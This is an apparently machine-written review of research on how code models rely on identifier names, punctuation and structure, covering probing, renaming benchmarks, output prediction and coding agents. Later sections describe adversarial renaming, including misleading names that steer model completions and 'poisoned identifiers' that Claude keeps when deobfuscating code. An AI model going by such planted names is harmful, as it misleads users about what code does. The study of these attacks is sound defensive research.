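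The placeholders could produce much of that pattern. DOBF numbers names from zero in every program, so `VAR_0` and `VAR_1` appear in almost every renamed program, and a model that matches names would treat even unrelated programs as similar. To remove this effect, an experimenter could draw each program's placeholder numbers at random from a large range, so that two programs rarely share one. If the groups still overlapped more than with the original names, the loss of the names' meaning would be the better explanation.

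Overlap between the groups also does not reliably show how well search works. Suppose one query has a similarity of 0.99 to a correct program and 0.98 to a wrong one, while another query's similarities are 0.95 and 0.94. Both queries rank the correct program first, but the groups overlap because the first query's wrong program scores higher than the second query's correct one. Search scores for the version with both sides renamed would have been more informative, but Huang and colleagues did not report them.

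### Similarities crowded near 1

Embeddings of code often have a large component in common, which pushes every cosine similarity towards 1. For example, two programs with embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite second entries, but their similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98, because the first entry dominates. If the average embedding of all Java programs is (10, 0), the 10 carries no information specific to either program. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1.

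In such a space, a fall in similarity from 0.97 to 0.96 may be large. If unrelated programs average 0.95, the fall has used up half of the margin between related and unrelated pairs. A result such as "renaming lowered similarity by only 1%" therefore means little unless the fall is compared with the gap between related and unrelated programs, or turned into a ranking.

Rankings are less sensitive to the shared component. *Language Agnostic Code Embeddings* (2023) centered UniXcoder's embeddings by subtracting the average vector, and the MRR in a code-to-code search went from 97.62 to 97.67. That score had little room to rise, but centering could have lowered it.

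Search has another advantage when the experimenter alters all the candidates. Suppose the placeholders move every candidate's vector x by the same amount c, simply because they look unusual. For a query q, the numerator of the cosine becomes

q · (x + c) = q · x + q · c

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect their ranking. The shift can still affect the ranking through the lengths of the vectors, but much of its effect cancels out. The effect doesn't cancel if only one candidate has placeholders, as in the later selection test with Code Llama.

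### What averaging does to order

Averaging token vectors ignores their order, so token order can affect a program's embedding only by changing the vectors themselves. The size of this effect depends on the model, and the best recent measurements are for English text.

*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* cut texts into blocks of eight, four, two or one word, shuffled the blocks, and compared the averaged embeddings of the shuffled texts with those of the originals.

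| Vectors averaged | Blocks of eight words | Single words |
|---|---|---|
| T5, after its layers have added context | 0.906 | 0.729 |
| BERT, after its layers have added context | 0.890 | 0.724 |
| T5, before any context | about 0.90 | about 0.90 |

The last row is a control. A vector without context is the same wherever the word stands, so in principle the similarity should be exactly 1. It is about 0.1 lower, probably because of something other than order, such as words that split into different tokens after the move. Compared with this control, shuffling blocks of eight words had no detectable effect on the averaged T5 embeddings, and even a full shuffle left them quite similar to the originals. The averages from RoBERTa and GPT-2 changed less than those from T5 and BERT.

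Lines in `twoSum` average about ten tokens, so line shuffling is closer to the mild end of this scale. Some of UniXcoder's apparent insensitivity to it may come from the averaging, but we can't tell how much from the English figures.

Information about order may also lie in parts of the embedding that contribute little to cosine similarity. The same work reduced T5's 512-number vectors to the 32 directions in which they varied most. In this test, the similarity between the average vectors for original and fully shuffled text was 0.777 with all directions and 0.966 with only those 32, so the discarded directions had carried most of the difference.

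Averaging vectors can lose how spread out they are, as well as their order. For example, (1, 0) and (3, 2) have the same average as two vectors that are both (2, 1). Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often real texts have similar averages but different spreads. Their score multiplies the closeness of the averages by the distance between the spreads, both measured from 0 to 1, so 0 means that averaging hides no such difference. BERT scored 0.396 on pairs of Wikipedia texts. GTE, a version of BERT trained to place similar texts close together, scored 0.018. Of the seven other models trained this way, six also scored lower than the models they came from, and all-MiniLM-L12-v2 scored higher.

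Guo and colleagues trained UniXcoder's averaged embeddings in a similar way, so this kind of loss may be small there too. But the spread of a set of vectors, like their average, doesn't depend on their order, so a good score on this measure is not evidence that the embeddings preserve order.

*ReverseEOL* (2026) obtained embeddings from LLaMA-2-7B with prompts and compared them using CKA, which gives 1 when two sets of embeddings arrange the same texts in the same way. Different prompts gave values above 0.90. Reversing or shuffling the text gave 0.67 to 0.71, so changing the text's order affected the embeddings more than changing the prompt did.

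### Eight questions for a linear probe

Search compares whole programs. A linear probe instead asks whether a model's vectors contain one particular piece of information. The experimenter freezes the model, collects its vectors for many examples, and fits a simple rule to them. For a yes-or-no question the rule is to answer yes if

w · h + b > 0

where h is the model's vector and training sets only w and b. The rule is so simple that if it works, the model must already have made the information easy to read off.

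Troshin and Chirkova (2022) designed eight such tests in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*. The last column gives the error of PLBART, a 140-million-parameter model, on unaltered code.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Token Path Type | The route from the top of the syntax tree to a token | 1.1% |
| AST Depth | How deep the syntax tree is | 0.82 on average |
| Is Variable Declared | Whether a variable exists at the point where the code prints it | 4.2% |
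| Edge Prediction in Data Flow Graph | Whether a value passes between two tokens, and how | 16.7% |
| Variable Name | Which of 15 common names a hidden variable had | 18.6% |
| Is Variable Misused | Whether the code uses the wrong variable | 8.0% |
| Algorithm | Whether a solution to one contest problem is correct | 24.6% |
| Readability | Whether programmers found the code readable | 21.6% |

The first six tasks used 10,000 Java functions. For the Algorithm task, Troshin and Chirkova collected 550 accepted and 384 rejected Python solutions to a problem about repeated characters in a string. The Readability task had only 200 examples. For tasks about a whole program, the probe received the average of all the program's token vectors, as in the search experiment. For the other tasks, it received the vectors of the tokens in question. Troshin and Chirkova used the model layer that worked best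 for each task.

They then altered the code given to PLBART and to BERT, which was trained on ordinary text. They renamed identifiers consistently to `var1`, `var2` and so on, or replaced every keyword or every punctuation mark with MASK.

Masking punctuation did the most harm on every task except Variable Name, where renaming did. Without punctuation, PLBART performed about as well as BERT or worse, so it had lost most of the benefit of training on code. Masking keywords had no significant effect. On Algorithm and Readability, PLBART barely beat a classifier that only counted words even when the code was unaltered, so we can't learn much from altering the code on those two tasks.

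### Questions whose answers are in the punctuation

Is Variable Declared shows why punctuation came out ahead. In `twoSum`, the variable `i` exists only inside the loop. Suppose the test inserts this line just before the brace that closes the loop:

```java
System.out.println(i);
```

The code is valid when the new line comes before the brace, but the compiler rejects it when the line comes just after. Both versions contain exactly the same tokens, so their validity depends only on the line's position.

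After masking, all brackets, commas and semicolons look the same. The only remaining clue is that the valid version has two MASKs before `System` and the faulty one has three. A programmer would also struggle to tell which version is valid from that. The probe's failure shows that the braces are needed to answer this question, which we could have worked out from the rules of Java.

The syntax-tree tasks are similar, since brackets mark much of the nesting they test. Renaming removes far less of the information needed to answer these questions. With consistent placeholders, every use of `var3` still points to the same variable, so the names still identify variables but no longer describe them. Following a value from one line to another only requires names that identify variables. Troshin and Chirkova therefore showed that a model can answer such questions without meaningful identifiers, but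 not that it can answer them without any identifiers.

The changes also differed greatly in size. Troshin and Chirkova count operators such as `<` as punctuation, so masking punctuation in `twoSum` would replace 57 of the 103 tokens, compared with 13 for keywords. They had no condition that masked an equal number of random tokens, so some of the gap may reflect the number of tokens masked.

### Whether to retrain the probe

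After altering the code, an experimenter can either reuse the probe fitted to vectors of the original code or fit a new one to vectors of the altered code, and the results have different meanings.

A probe trained on the original code can fail on masked code even when the embedding still contains the information it needs. For example, a probe might use a single number in the embedding that is 1 when the variable is declared and −1 when it isn't, and predict "declared" if the number is above 0. If masking adds 2 to this number everywhere, the values become 3 and 1, and the probe always predicts "declared". If the variable is undeclared in half of the examples, the probe gets half of them wrong. A new probe trained on the masked code would learn a threshold of 2 and make no mistakes.

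A drop with the old probe can therefore mean that the information has disappeared or that it has moved. A drop with a new probe is better evidence that the information has become hard to extract, at least with a linear rule, but it doesn't show whether the altered code lacked the information or the model failed to process unfamiliar input.

Troshin and Chirkova don't say whether they fitted new probes for each altered version of the code. It seems more likely that they did, because they normally trained and tested probes on different parts of the same dataset, and repeating that with altered code would require new probes. Their ranking of punctuation above names is harder to interpret without knowing whether they did.

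### How both results can hold

The search and probing experiments agree more than their main findings suggest. In both, removing keywords did little harm. Names mattered most in search and in probes for the meaning of a name. The clearest difference concerns punctuation, where the tasks required different information. Two solutions to `twoSum` may have quite different nesting, so knowing exactly where each block ends does little to help a model match them. The words `nums` and `target` help much more. For a question about scope, knowing where blocks end is much more useful than knowing the names.

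The two studies also took their vectors from different layers. Troshin and Chirkova found that the middle layers, roughly the fourth to the tenth, usually gave the best answers about syntax and data flow, while the last layers were best for predicting a variable's name. Huang and colleagues used only the last layer of UniXcoder. If UniXcoder's layers divide the work in the same way, their search test used the layers where names are most prominent, and a search using a middle layer might have depended more on punctuation. These two experiments can't confirm this, because they used different models and removed the symbols differently, one with blanks and the other with MASK. Running the search and the probes on the same altered programs, in the same model and at every layer, would separate these explanations.

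Further training can change how much information a probe recovers from a model's vectors. When Troshin and Chirkova trained PLBART to detect faulty code or to recognise programs that do the same thing, its vectors lost more of the probed information than after training on generation tasks. The vectors lost almost none after training to translate Python into Java.

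## Measuring the effect in task performance

Users of a code model usually see its search results, summaries or predictions rather than its embeddings, and renaming affects these outputs very unequally. In 2023, Wang and colleagues found that renaming cut GraphCodeBERT's Java search score by about 53 points, and concluded that code models rely heavily on well-chosen names. *Which Features Are Learned by CodeBERT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reports the same search figures and adds a second task, deciding whether two Java programs do the same thing. Replacing all the names lowered the score on that task only from 94.87% to 86.77%.

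The model was retrained on renamed code for both tasks, so unfamiliar placeholders are unlikely to explain the difference. It probably matters more that search matches an English query to code, while the other task compares two programs. A query such as "find two numbers that add up to a target" shares words with `twoSum`, `nums` and `target`. Without those names, the model has to connect the English to a subtraction and a table lookup.

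The same distinction applies to other tasks. A reader can work out what the renamed `twoSum` returns for a given list by following the code, and can find the type of `VAR_2` in the line that creates it. The purpose of a function can be much harder to recover. A function that returns `VAR_0 * VAR_1` might calculate a tax, a discount or a commission, and only the original names would show which. Queyrut and colleagues found that even when models could search the whole obfuscated project, they recovered at most 32.93% of field names exactly, and field names were the easiest kind to recover.

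### Four tasks under four kinds of names

Shen and colleagues used their Face/Off framework to test nine models from 2020 to 2024 on four tasks. In search, the model finds the code that fits an English description. In matching, it predicts whether a description fits a piece of code. In completion, it finishes a Python function from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. In summarisation, it describes the code in one sentence.

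The table covers the first three. Search scores are mean reciprocal ranks out of 100, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Model | Original | Similar | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | CodeBERT | 93.05 | 84.19 | 72.77 | 37.06 |
| Search | GraphCodeBERT | 93.98 | 86.78 | 79.81 | 45.82 |
| Search | Text-embedding-3 | 91.48 | 78.13 | 72.15 | 47.21 |
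| Matching | GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.27 | 71.46 | 67.61 | 57.16 |
| Matching | Llama 3 70B | 93.96 | 91.77 | 87.56 | 70.61 |
| Matching | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.52 | 86.58 | 85.26 | 73.08 |
| Matching | GPT-4o-mini | 88.26 | 84.65 | 79.73 | 67.89 |
| Completion | GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.93 | 61.42 | 65.35 | 55.51 |
| Completion | Llama 3 70B | 62.20 | 52.28 | 58.26 | 40.94 |
| Completion | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.22 | 83.07 | 89.37 | 57.48 |
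| Completion | GPT-4o-mini | 88.19 | 76.38 | 83.85 | 73.22 |

Performance fell most on code search. Neutral names lowered CodeBERT's score by about 20 points, and misleading names lowered it by 56. OpenAI's Text-embedding-3, a commercial model from 2024, did no better than GraphCodeBERT with neutral names.

The matching scores fell almost entirely because the models rejected correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 76.51% of the correct descriptions with the original names and 59.45% with neutral names. It rejected every wrong description in both conditions, which was easy because they came from unrelated programs. Misleading names also led to some false acceptances. Llama 3 accepted about 18% of the wrong descriptions, after rejecting all of them with the original names.

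GPT-3.5-turbo's matching scores for similar and neutral names may be swapped, because its accuracy with neutral names was 71.46 and 71.47 in two other tests in the same paper. If so, neutral names lowered its accuracy less than similar names did.

This happened to all four models in completion, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored higher with neutral names than with the originals. Its gain of about three points represents at most about five problems, so it could be chance. Shen and colleagues suggest that a near-synonym can bring in associations that a placeholder such as `var0` doesn't have. The names were also a small part of the input, and the operations in the first lines of a function may be enough to indicate how it continues. HumanEval dates from 2021, so some models may have memorized the solutions.

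### Summaries and the wording of the reference

For the summaries, Shen and colleagues again used ROUGE-L, which rewards shared wording.

| Model | Original | Similar | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.81 | 15.33 | 14.44 | 13.73 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 19.92 | 17.34 | 15.94 | 14.55 |
| Llama 3 70B | 17.82 | 15.48 | 15.28 | 13.71 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 18.75 | 14.08 | 14.97 | 12.76 |
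| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 22.22 | 15.88 | 13.63 | 12.31 |
| CodeT5 | 22.64 | 16.98 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| CodeBERT | 19.50 | 13.24 | 13.75 | 9.84 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 20.06 | 15.87 | 12.98 | 9.66 |

For the first four models, similar names caused at least 65% of the loss that neutral names caused, and for GPT-3.5-turbo they caused more. If the similar names kept most of the meaning, much of this loss must come from the wording of the summaries. A model that reads `goal` instead of `target` may write an equally good summary with "goal" in it and lose credit because the human wrote "target". However, Shen and colleagues chose the similar names using CodeBERT's vectors, and some may have changed the meaning more than intended. The drop from neutral to misleading names is easier to interpret because neither kind of name contains the words of the reference summary.

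### Losing a cue and following a false one

A model could score lower with misleading names because it lacked the original names or because the new ones misled it. To separate the two explanations, Shen and colleagues showed each model a program with two descriptions, the correct one and one that described the program from which they had taken the misleading names. The model had to choose between them, so guessing would score 50%.

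| Model | Original | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84 | 81.35 | 52.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63 | 98.63 | 73.27 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98 | 98.63 | 78.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98 | 98.98 | 76.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo lost about 11 points when neutral names replaced the original ones, and another 29 when the replacements were false names from a donor program. The other three models lost almost nothing with neutral names, so nearly all of their drop came from following the donor's names. GPT-4o-mini chose the donor's description for about one program in four.

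In the matching results for neutrally named code, GPT-4o-mini accepted only 59.45% of correct descriptions, but it picked the correct description 98.98% of the time when the alternative was wrong. Evidently it could still tell which description fitted better, but had become less willing to accept a description on its own. The choice was easy, though, because the two descriptions came from unrelated programs. Neutral names might have reduced accuracy more if both descriptions had been about, for instance, searching a list.

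Shen and colleagues also found that, with misleading names, the summaries resembled the donor's description more than a random one, although they still resembled the correct description most. In one completion example, Face/Off renamed a mean-absolute-deviation function `even_odd_count`. The function's first line still divided the sum of a list by its length, but GPT-3.5-turbo went on to count the even and odd numbers and return the difference, and the function failed its tests. With neutral names, the model had completed the same function correctly.

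*NameTrap* (2026), a test of coding agents, likewise found that deliberately misleading names affected the agents' output far more than neutral or random names did.

### Predicting a variable's type

All four Face/Off tasks give a model some legitimate reason to use names, so Shen and colleagues added a control that could be solved without them. They took 317 variables from 217 Python projects and kept only those whose type was clear from the surrounding code. For example, if a program contains `count = 0` and later adds 1 to `count`, the variable is an integer whatever its name. They removed type labels and comments, and asked the models to choose among 15 types. For misleading names, they used real names that usually belong to a different type.

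| Model | Original | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6% | 79.5% | 84.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.5% | 88.3% | 89.0% |

Replacing the original names produced no statistically significant change in scores. The largest change, a drop of about three points for GPT-4o-mini, amounted to ten variables. The only significant difference was between GPT-4o-mini's two renamed conditions. The model scored 5.4 points higher with misleading names than with neutral ones, the opposite of what one would expect if misleading names hurt performance.

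These models, all from 2024, evidently didn't need a variable's name to identify an obvious type. But Shen and colleagues renamed only one variable at a time in this control, whereas the main experiments replaced all the local names. Most of the variables also had simple types, such as numbers and text, on which the models already scored close to the maximum. The control would be more comparable to the main experiments if it replaced all the local names and included harder types.

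### Summaries of classes and of contest solutions

Le and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on two kinds of Python code. ClassEval contains classes, such as the Minesweeper game described earlier, which bundle data with the functions that work on it. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming contest problems. GPT-4o rated how well each summary matched the meaning of a reference, so a correct paraphrase didn't lose points as it would under ROUGE-L. Scores run from 0 to 100, and each pair gives the scores before and after renaming.

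| Model | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval, whole class | ClassEval, single methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.3 → 58.7 | 65.9 → 44.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 55.9 → 49.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 56.2 → 51.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.5 → 78.2 | 86.2 → 66.4 | 56.0 → 48.1 |

Scores for whole classes fell by 11 to 29 points. Scores for contest solutions fell by less than 6, except Llama 4 Maverick's, which rose slightly. The paper's text gives that model's score on renamed code as 80.2, not 78.2, which would make the gain a little larger. GPT-4o's score fell the most on ClassEval, even though it judged its own output.

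Le and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much names contribute in each collection. The median variable name has about eight characters in ClassEval and two in LiveCodeBench, where many are single letters. Contest solutions also tend to use recognisable algorithms. One function compares each character in a string with its mirror image at the other end and writes the smaller of the two in both places. The result must read the same in both directions, so a model can infer that the function makes palindromes without the function's name. If the code represents a minefield as a grid of numbers, its structure gives no similar clue to what the grid is.

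Within a single task, the same models can therefore appear to rely heavily on names or hardly at all, depending on whose code the experimenter chooses.

### Predicting what a program returns

If a model predicts a program's output by following each step, the names in the code shouldn't matter. Le and colleagues tested this by asking the same four models to reason step by step. They kept only programs with many branches, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. The figures are percentages of correct answers on a single attempt, averaged over five runs.

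| Model | Original | Neutral | Visually ambiguous | From another field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ClassEval** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| **LiveCodeBench** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
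| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Many of these differences are small in terms of programs. A six-point drop is about two of the 37 ClassEval programs, or about six of the 96 from LiveCodeBench. If each program counts as simply right or wrong, a score of 76.6% on 37 programs has a standard error of about seven points, so GPT-4o's fall to 70.2% means little by itself. Repeating the test five times reduces the randomness in the model's answers but adds no new programs. (Every LiveCodeBench figure is a multiple of 1/147, cut off after one decimal place, so the scores there probably count 147 test cases from the 96 programs.)

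Of the 32 scores for renamed code, 31 are lower than the corresponding score for the original code. These comparisons aren't independent, since they use the same programs and the same eight original scores, but a pattern this regular is unlikely to be noise alone.

Misleading names did the most harm in all four Face/Off tasks but the least on LiveCodeBench, where they lowered scores by 3 points on average, compared with 7 for neutral names, 9 for names from another field and 14 for visually ambiguous names. The difference makes sense if these larger models were mostly following the code. A model that is keeping track of values can use a misleading name as a label like any other readable word, but names such as `lIlI` and `lIIl` make the tracking itself harder. DeepSeek V3's results on ClassEval fit this explanation well, since it lost about 21 points with ambiguous names and no more than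 5 with any of the others.

Smaller models behaved differently in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, which tested models released between 2023 and 2025, with at most 8 billion parameters, on 20 short functions. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B predicted 63.8% of outputs correctly with the original names, 64.2% with uninformative ones and 51.8% with misleading ones. SmolLM3-3B scored 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%. The 50 students who had attempted the same functions scored about the same in all three conditions (40.5%, 38.7% and 38.0%). A 12-point drop on 20 functions is only two or three functions, but both models' accuracy fell noticeably only with misleading names. The models may have inferred what a function did from its names when they couldn't follow the code reliably.

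### Whether the models remembered the answers

Le and colleagues attribute the drops in output prediction performance to memorisation. They think a familiar name can cue an answer that the model saw in training, and renaming removes that cue. To test this, they had GPT-4o write new inputs for each program, chosen so that the correct output differed from the published one. They excluded programs with few possible outputs, such as those that return only true or false, and counted how often a model gave the old output for the new input.

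| Model, on LiveCodeBench | Original | Visually ambiguous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Such answers were almost absent on ClassEval. The LiveCodeBench counts are small, and some of the answers could be ordinary mistakes that happened to match the old output, especially if that output was a common value such as 0 or 1. But ordinary mistakes should become more frequent when the names are harder to read. Memorisation is a good explanation for why GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick gave the old outputs less often on the new inputs when names were ambiguous, even though they made more errors on the original inputs.

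The loss of memorised answers explains less of the drop in accuracy than difficulty in telling variables apart. With misleading names, GPT-4o gave the old output 2 times instead of 13, so the names had largely stopped triggering memorised answers, yet its accuracy on the original inputs fell only from 82.9% to 82.3%. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench, but its accuracy still fell 7.5 points with ambiguous names. The new inputs may still have hidden some memorisation, because a familiar input could also help a model recall an answer.

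A name can also help a model that has no stored answer. *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a Java program that calls `binomialCoefficient` with 3 and 2. The model recognised the name, recalled the mathematical formula and answered 3 without following the loop. After the researchers disguised the program, it worked through each step and again answered 3. This shortcut would work for inputs the model has never seen, so the test with new inputs wouldn't detect it. It fails only if the function's behaviour doesn't match its name.

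Rong and colleagues also measured how often four models from 2023 and 2024 could tell whether a statement about a program's output was true. They created false statements by altering correct ones and checked each statement by running it, for a total of 3,300 cases. Disguising the code lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points. For example, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 76.49% to 64.01% on one set, where guessing would score around 50%. The disguises combined renaming with dead code, rearranged control flow and indirect function calls, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss was due to renaming.

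### Adding a graph of the program

If models neglect structure, giving it to them explicitly might make them depend less on names. GraphCodeBERT, which adds data-flow information to CodeBERT's architecture, lost 14 points with neutral names in the Face/Off search test, while CodeBERT lost 20. It had no such advantage in summarisation, where it lost 7.1 points with neutral names and CodeBERT lost 5.8. Data flow may help a model match code to a description, but it doesn't contain the words needed for a summary.

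In *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025) tried this with Qwen2.5-Coder, a 2024 model. They combined each program's syntax tree, control flow and data flow into a graph. A separate trained module turned the graph into 32 vectors, which the language model received along with the code. Another language model then rated the summaries from 0 to 4.

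| Version of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Original names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2.78 | 2.71 | −2.5% |
| Fine-tuned on code and summaries | 2.83 | 2.40 | −15.2% |
| With the graph written out as text | 2.96 | 2.13 | −28% |
| With the graph module | 3.23 | 3.22 | −0.3% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, with changes of −4.1%, −17.2%, −28.6% and −1.6%.

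The graph module almost removed the effect of renaming, but that effect was already small in the unmodified model. Fine-tuning on ordinary code made the model much more dependent on names, perhaps because copying words from them is an easy way to produce a good summary. Writing the graph out as text made the results worse, although the text described the same structure as the module did. The model evidently needs structural information in a form it can use.

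Each node in the module's graph also came with its piece of source text, including names, so the extra training, and not only the structure, may have contributed to the module's success. The ratings also covered fluency and coherence, which a model can maintain while misunderstanding the code. This may be why the unmodified model lost so much less than the models in the ClassEval test.

### Translating disguised code

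None of the studies here tested a model released in the second half of 2026, but several tested stronger models than Face/Off did. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (Wen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2023 to 2025 on translating C++, Go, Java and JavaScript versions of the HumanEval programs into Python. A translation counted as correct if it passed the problem's tests.

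| Model | Original code | Disguised code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 71.8% | 59.6% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 57.1% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 14B | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 16.8% | 15.2% |

The two strongest models did about as well on disguised code as on the original. The paper's text describes Qwen3-Coder's result as a small loss, which contradicts its table. The disguised column combines five methods, including adding dead code and removing comments and spacing. For Java, Wen and colleagues also give the average of all seven models for each method. It was 54.1% with the original code, 58.2% with names such as `v0` and `v1`, and 56.6% with random names. Renaming therefore did not lower the average for translation from Java, although results differed greatly between models.

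Translation is a relatively easy task with renamed code, because a model can translate each operation without knowing what the program is for. The input could also include the problem's English description, and the instructions gave the name of the function to write, which in HumanEval often reveals its purpose. A model that knew the problem could have written a solution from this information alone.

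Asking models to restore the code before translating it lowered accuracy for six of the seven. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%. In one Java example, the restored version stopped a loop one item too early.

### Agents in renamed repositories

The newest models tested in a large renaming experiment include GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which Chen, Yang and colleagues ran as agents on real bug reports. Replacing names lowered the models' success rates by 6 to 7 points. The renaming tool split each name into words and replaced each word consistently, so `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. Unlike placeholders or synonyms, such names suggest a different subject, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing familiar names from the effect of the new ones.

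An agent also uses names to find the relevant files, which a model reading one function doesn't have to do. When Chen, Yang and colleagues applied all their changes together, agents took more actions, and more than 80% of the additional actions went into exploring the repository. Similarly, when agents only answered questions about a repository, they took 18% to 43% more actions, and the quality of their answers fell by up to 4.64 points. Measuring only the success rate would miss much of this effect, since an agent that searches for longer may still find the bug.

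### False names in restored code

In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) studied a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a task where names are part of the answer. He took a JavaScript simulation of objects that repel each other and gave its parts false names, such as `attraction` for the repulsion and `amplification` for the damping that slows the objects down. He then used an obfuscator to hide the names in an encoded table and rearrange the code. Claude had to turn the result back into readable code.

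The model kept false names in all eight basic runs and in all five runs with a second program, which finds the shortest path through a grid. It also kept them in all nine runs where the instructions told it to check the names, even when they warned that the names might be adversarial. When Guzmán Lorenzo asked it to write a fresh implementation based on the same code, `attraction` appeared in one run out of five and `amplification` in none. The new versions preserved the parts of the algorithm that he checked.

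Claude seemed to understand what the code did. In 15 of 17 runs with the simulation, it used a false name in the code but described the operation correctly in a comment or in the accompanying text. Judged only by the names in its output, the model would appear to have been fooled. Keeping the names was also defensible, because restoring code could mean recovering what the programmer wrote, and the hidden table was the best evidence of that. Guzmán Lorenzo judged the comments himself, knowing which names were false.

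The plausibility of a false name made little difference. Claude kept the name `combustion` for repulsion just as reliably as it kept `attraction`. But when every false name came from engineering, it corrected the names in all five runs, perhaps because names that all come from another field are easier to recognise as out of place.

The study covers 192 runs, nine of them with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but only two programs. In single exploratory runs with readable code, Claude Opus 4.6 easily corrected false names. In another test, a fresh copy of the model had to check each name in code that an earlier run had restored with false names and correct comments. It pointed out the mismatch in only two of three runs and fully corrected the code in none.

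## Controls that separate lost information from unfamiliar input

CodeBERT writes worse summaries when neutral names replace the original ones. The lower score doesn't show whether the model needed the information in the original names or handles text full of `var0` and `func0` badly because such text is rare in its training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much accuracy an image classifier can lose because its input is unfamiliar. They were evaluating methods that identify which pixels a classifier relies on, which were usually checked by erasing those pixels and measuring the drop in accuracy. Their classifier, ResNet-50, recognised 76.68% of the test images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, accuracy fell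 to 0.5%. New copies of the classifier trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information the task required, and most of the original drop came from the classifier's inexperience with damaged images.

Hase and colleagues think this argument is incomplete. They point out that the cause of a drop is clear for a single trained model, because the experimenter replaced some features and the prediction changed. A model trained on damaged input would be a different model. They object instead that a model's response to unfamiliar input depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights. For example, two copies of a code model trained on the same programs from different starting weights might make the same predictions on ordinary Java but different ones on Java without brackets.

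The measured drop is real whether it comes from lost information or unfamiliar input. A search model that does badly on renamed code will give users poor results when they search such code. The controls are needed for the stronger claim that the model was using information in the altered part.

### A random change of equal size

The control that takes the least compute is to damage the same number of randomly chosen tokens. It needs no training, only another run of the model for each random draw. If this lowers the score as much as masking the keywords did, the experiment gives no reason to think that keywords matter more to the model than other tokens.

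Perturbations of `twoSum` differ greatly in size:

| Perturbation | Tokens changed or moved | Share of the 103 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the keywords that direct control flow | 5 | 5% |
| Mask all keywords | 13 | 13% |
| Rename the five names that the function defines | 21 | 20% |
| Mask all identifiers | 31 | 30% |
| Swap the two lines around `else` | 33 | 32% |
| Mask all separators | 47 | 46% |
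| Mask all separators and operators | 57 | 55% |

Suppose that every token matters equally to a model, and that its score falls by 0.2 points for each token masked. If the code has 13 keywords and 47 separators, masking the keywords lowers the score by 2.6 points and masking the separators lowers it by 9.4. Masking 13 or 47 random tokens would lower the score by the same amounts, so the difference comes only from the number of tokens masked. Without this random-masking control, an experimenter would conclude that separators matter more than three times as much as keywords.

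The 2022 probing experiment is open to this objection. A mismatch in size matters less when the smaller change does more harm. In the SlimCode experiments, Wang and colleagues found that deleting identifiers lowered CodeBERT's search score more than four times as much as deleting symbols, even though it removed less than a third as many tokens. Removing equal numbers of tokens would be very unlikely to reverse that result.

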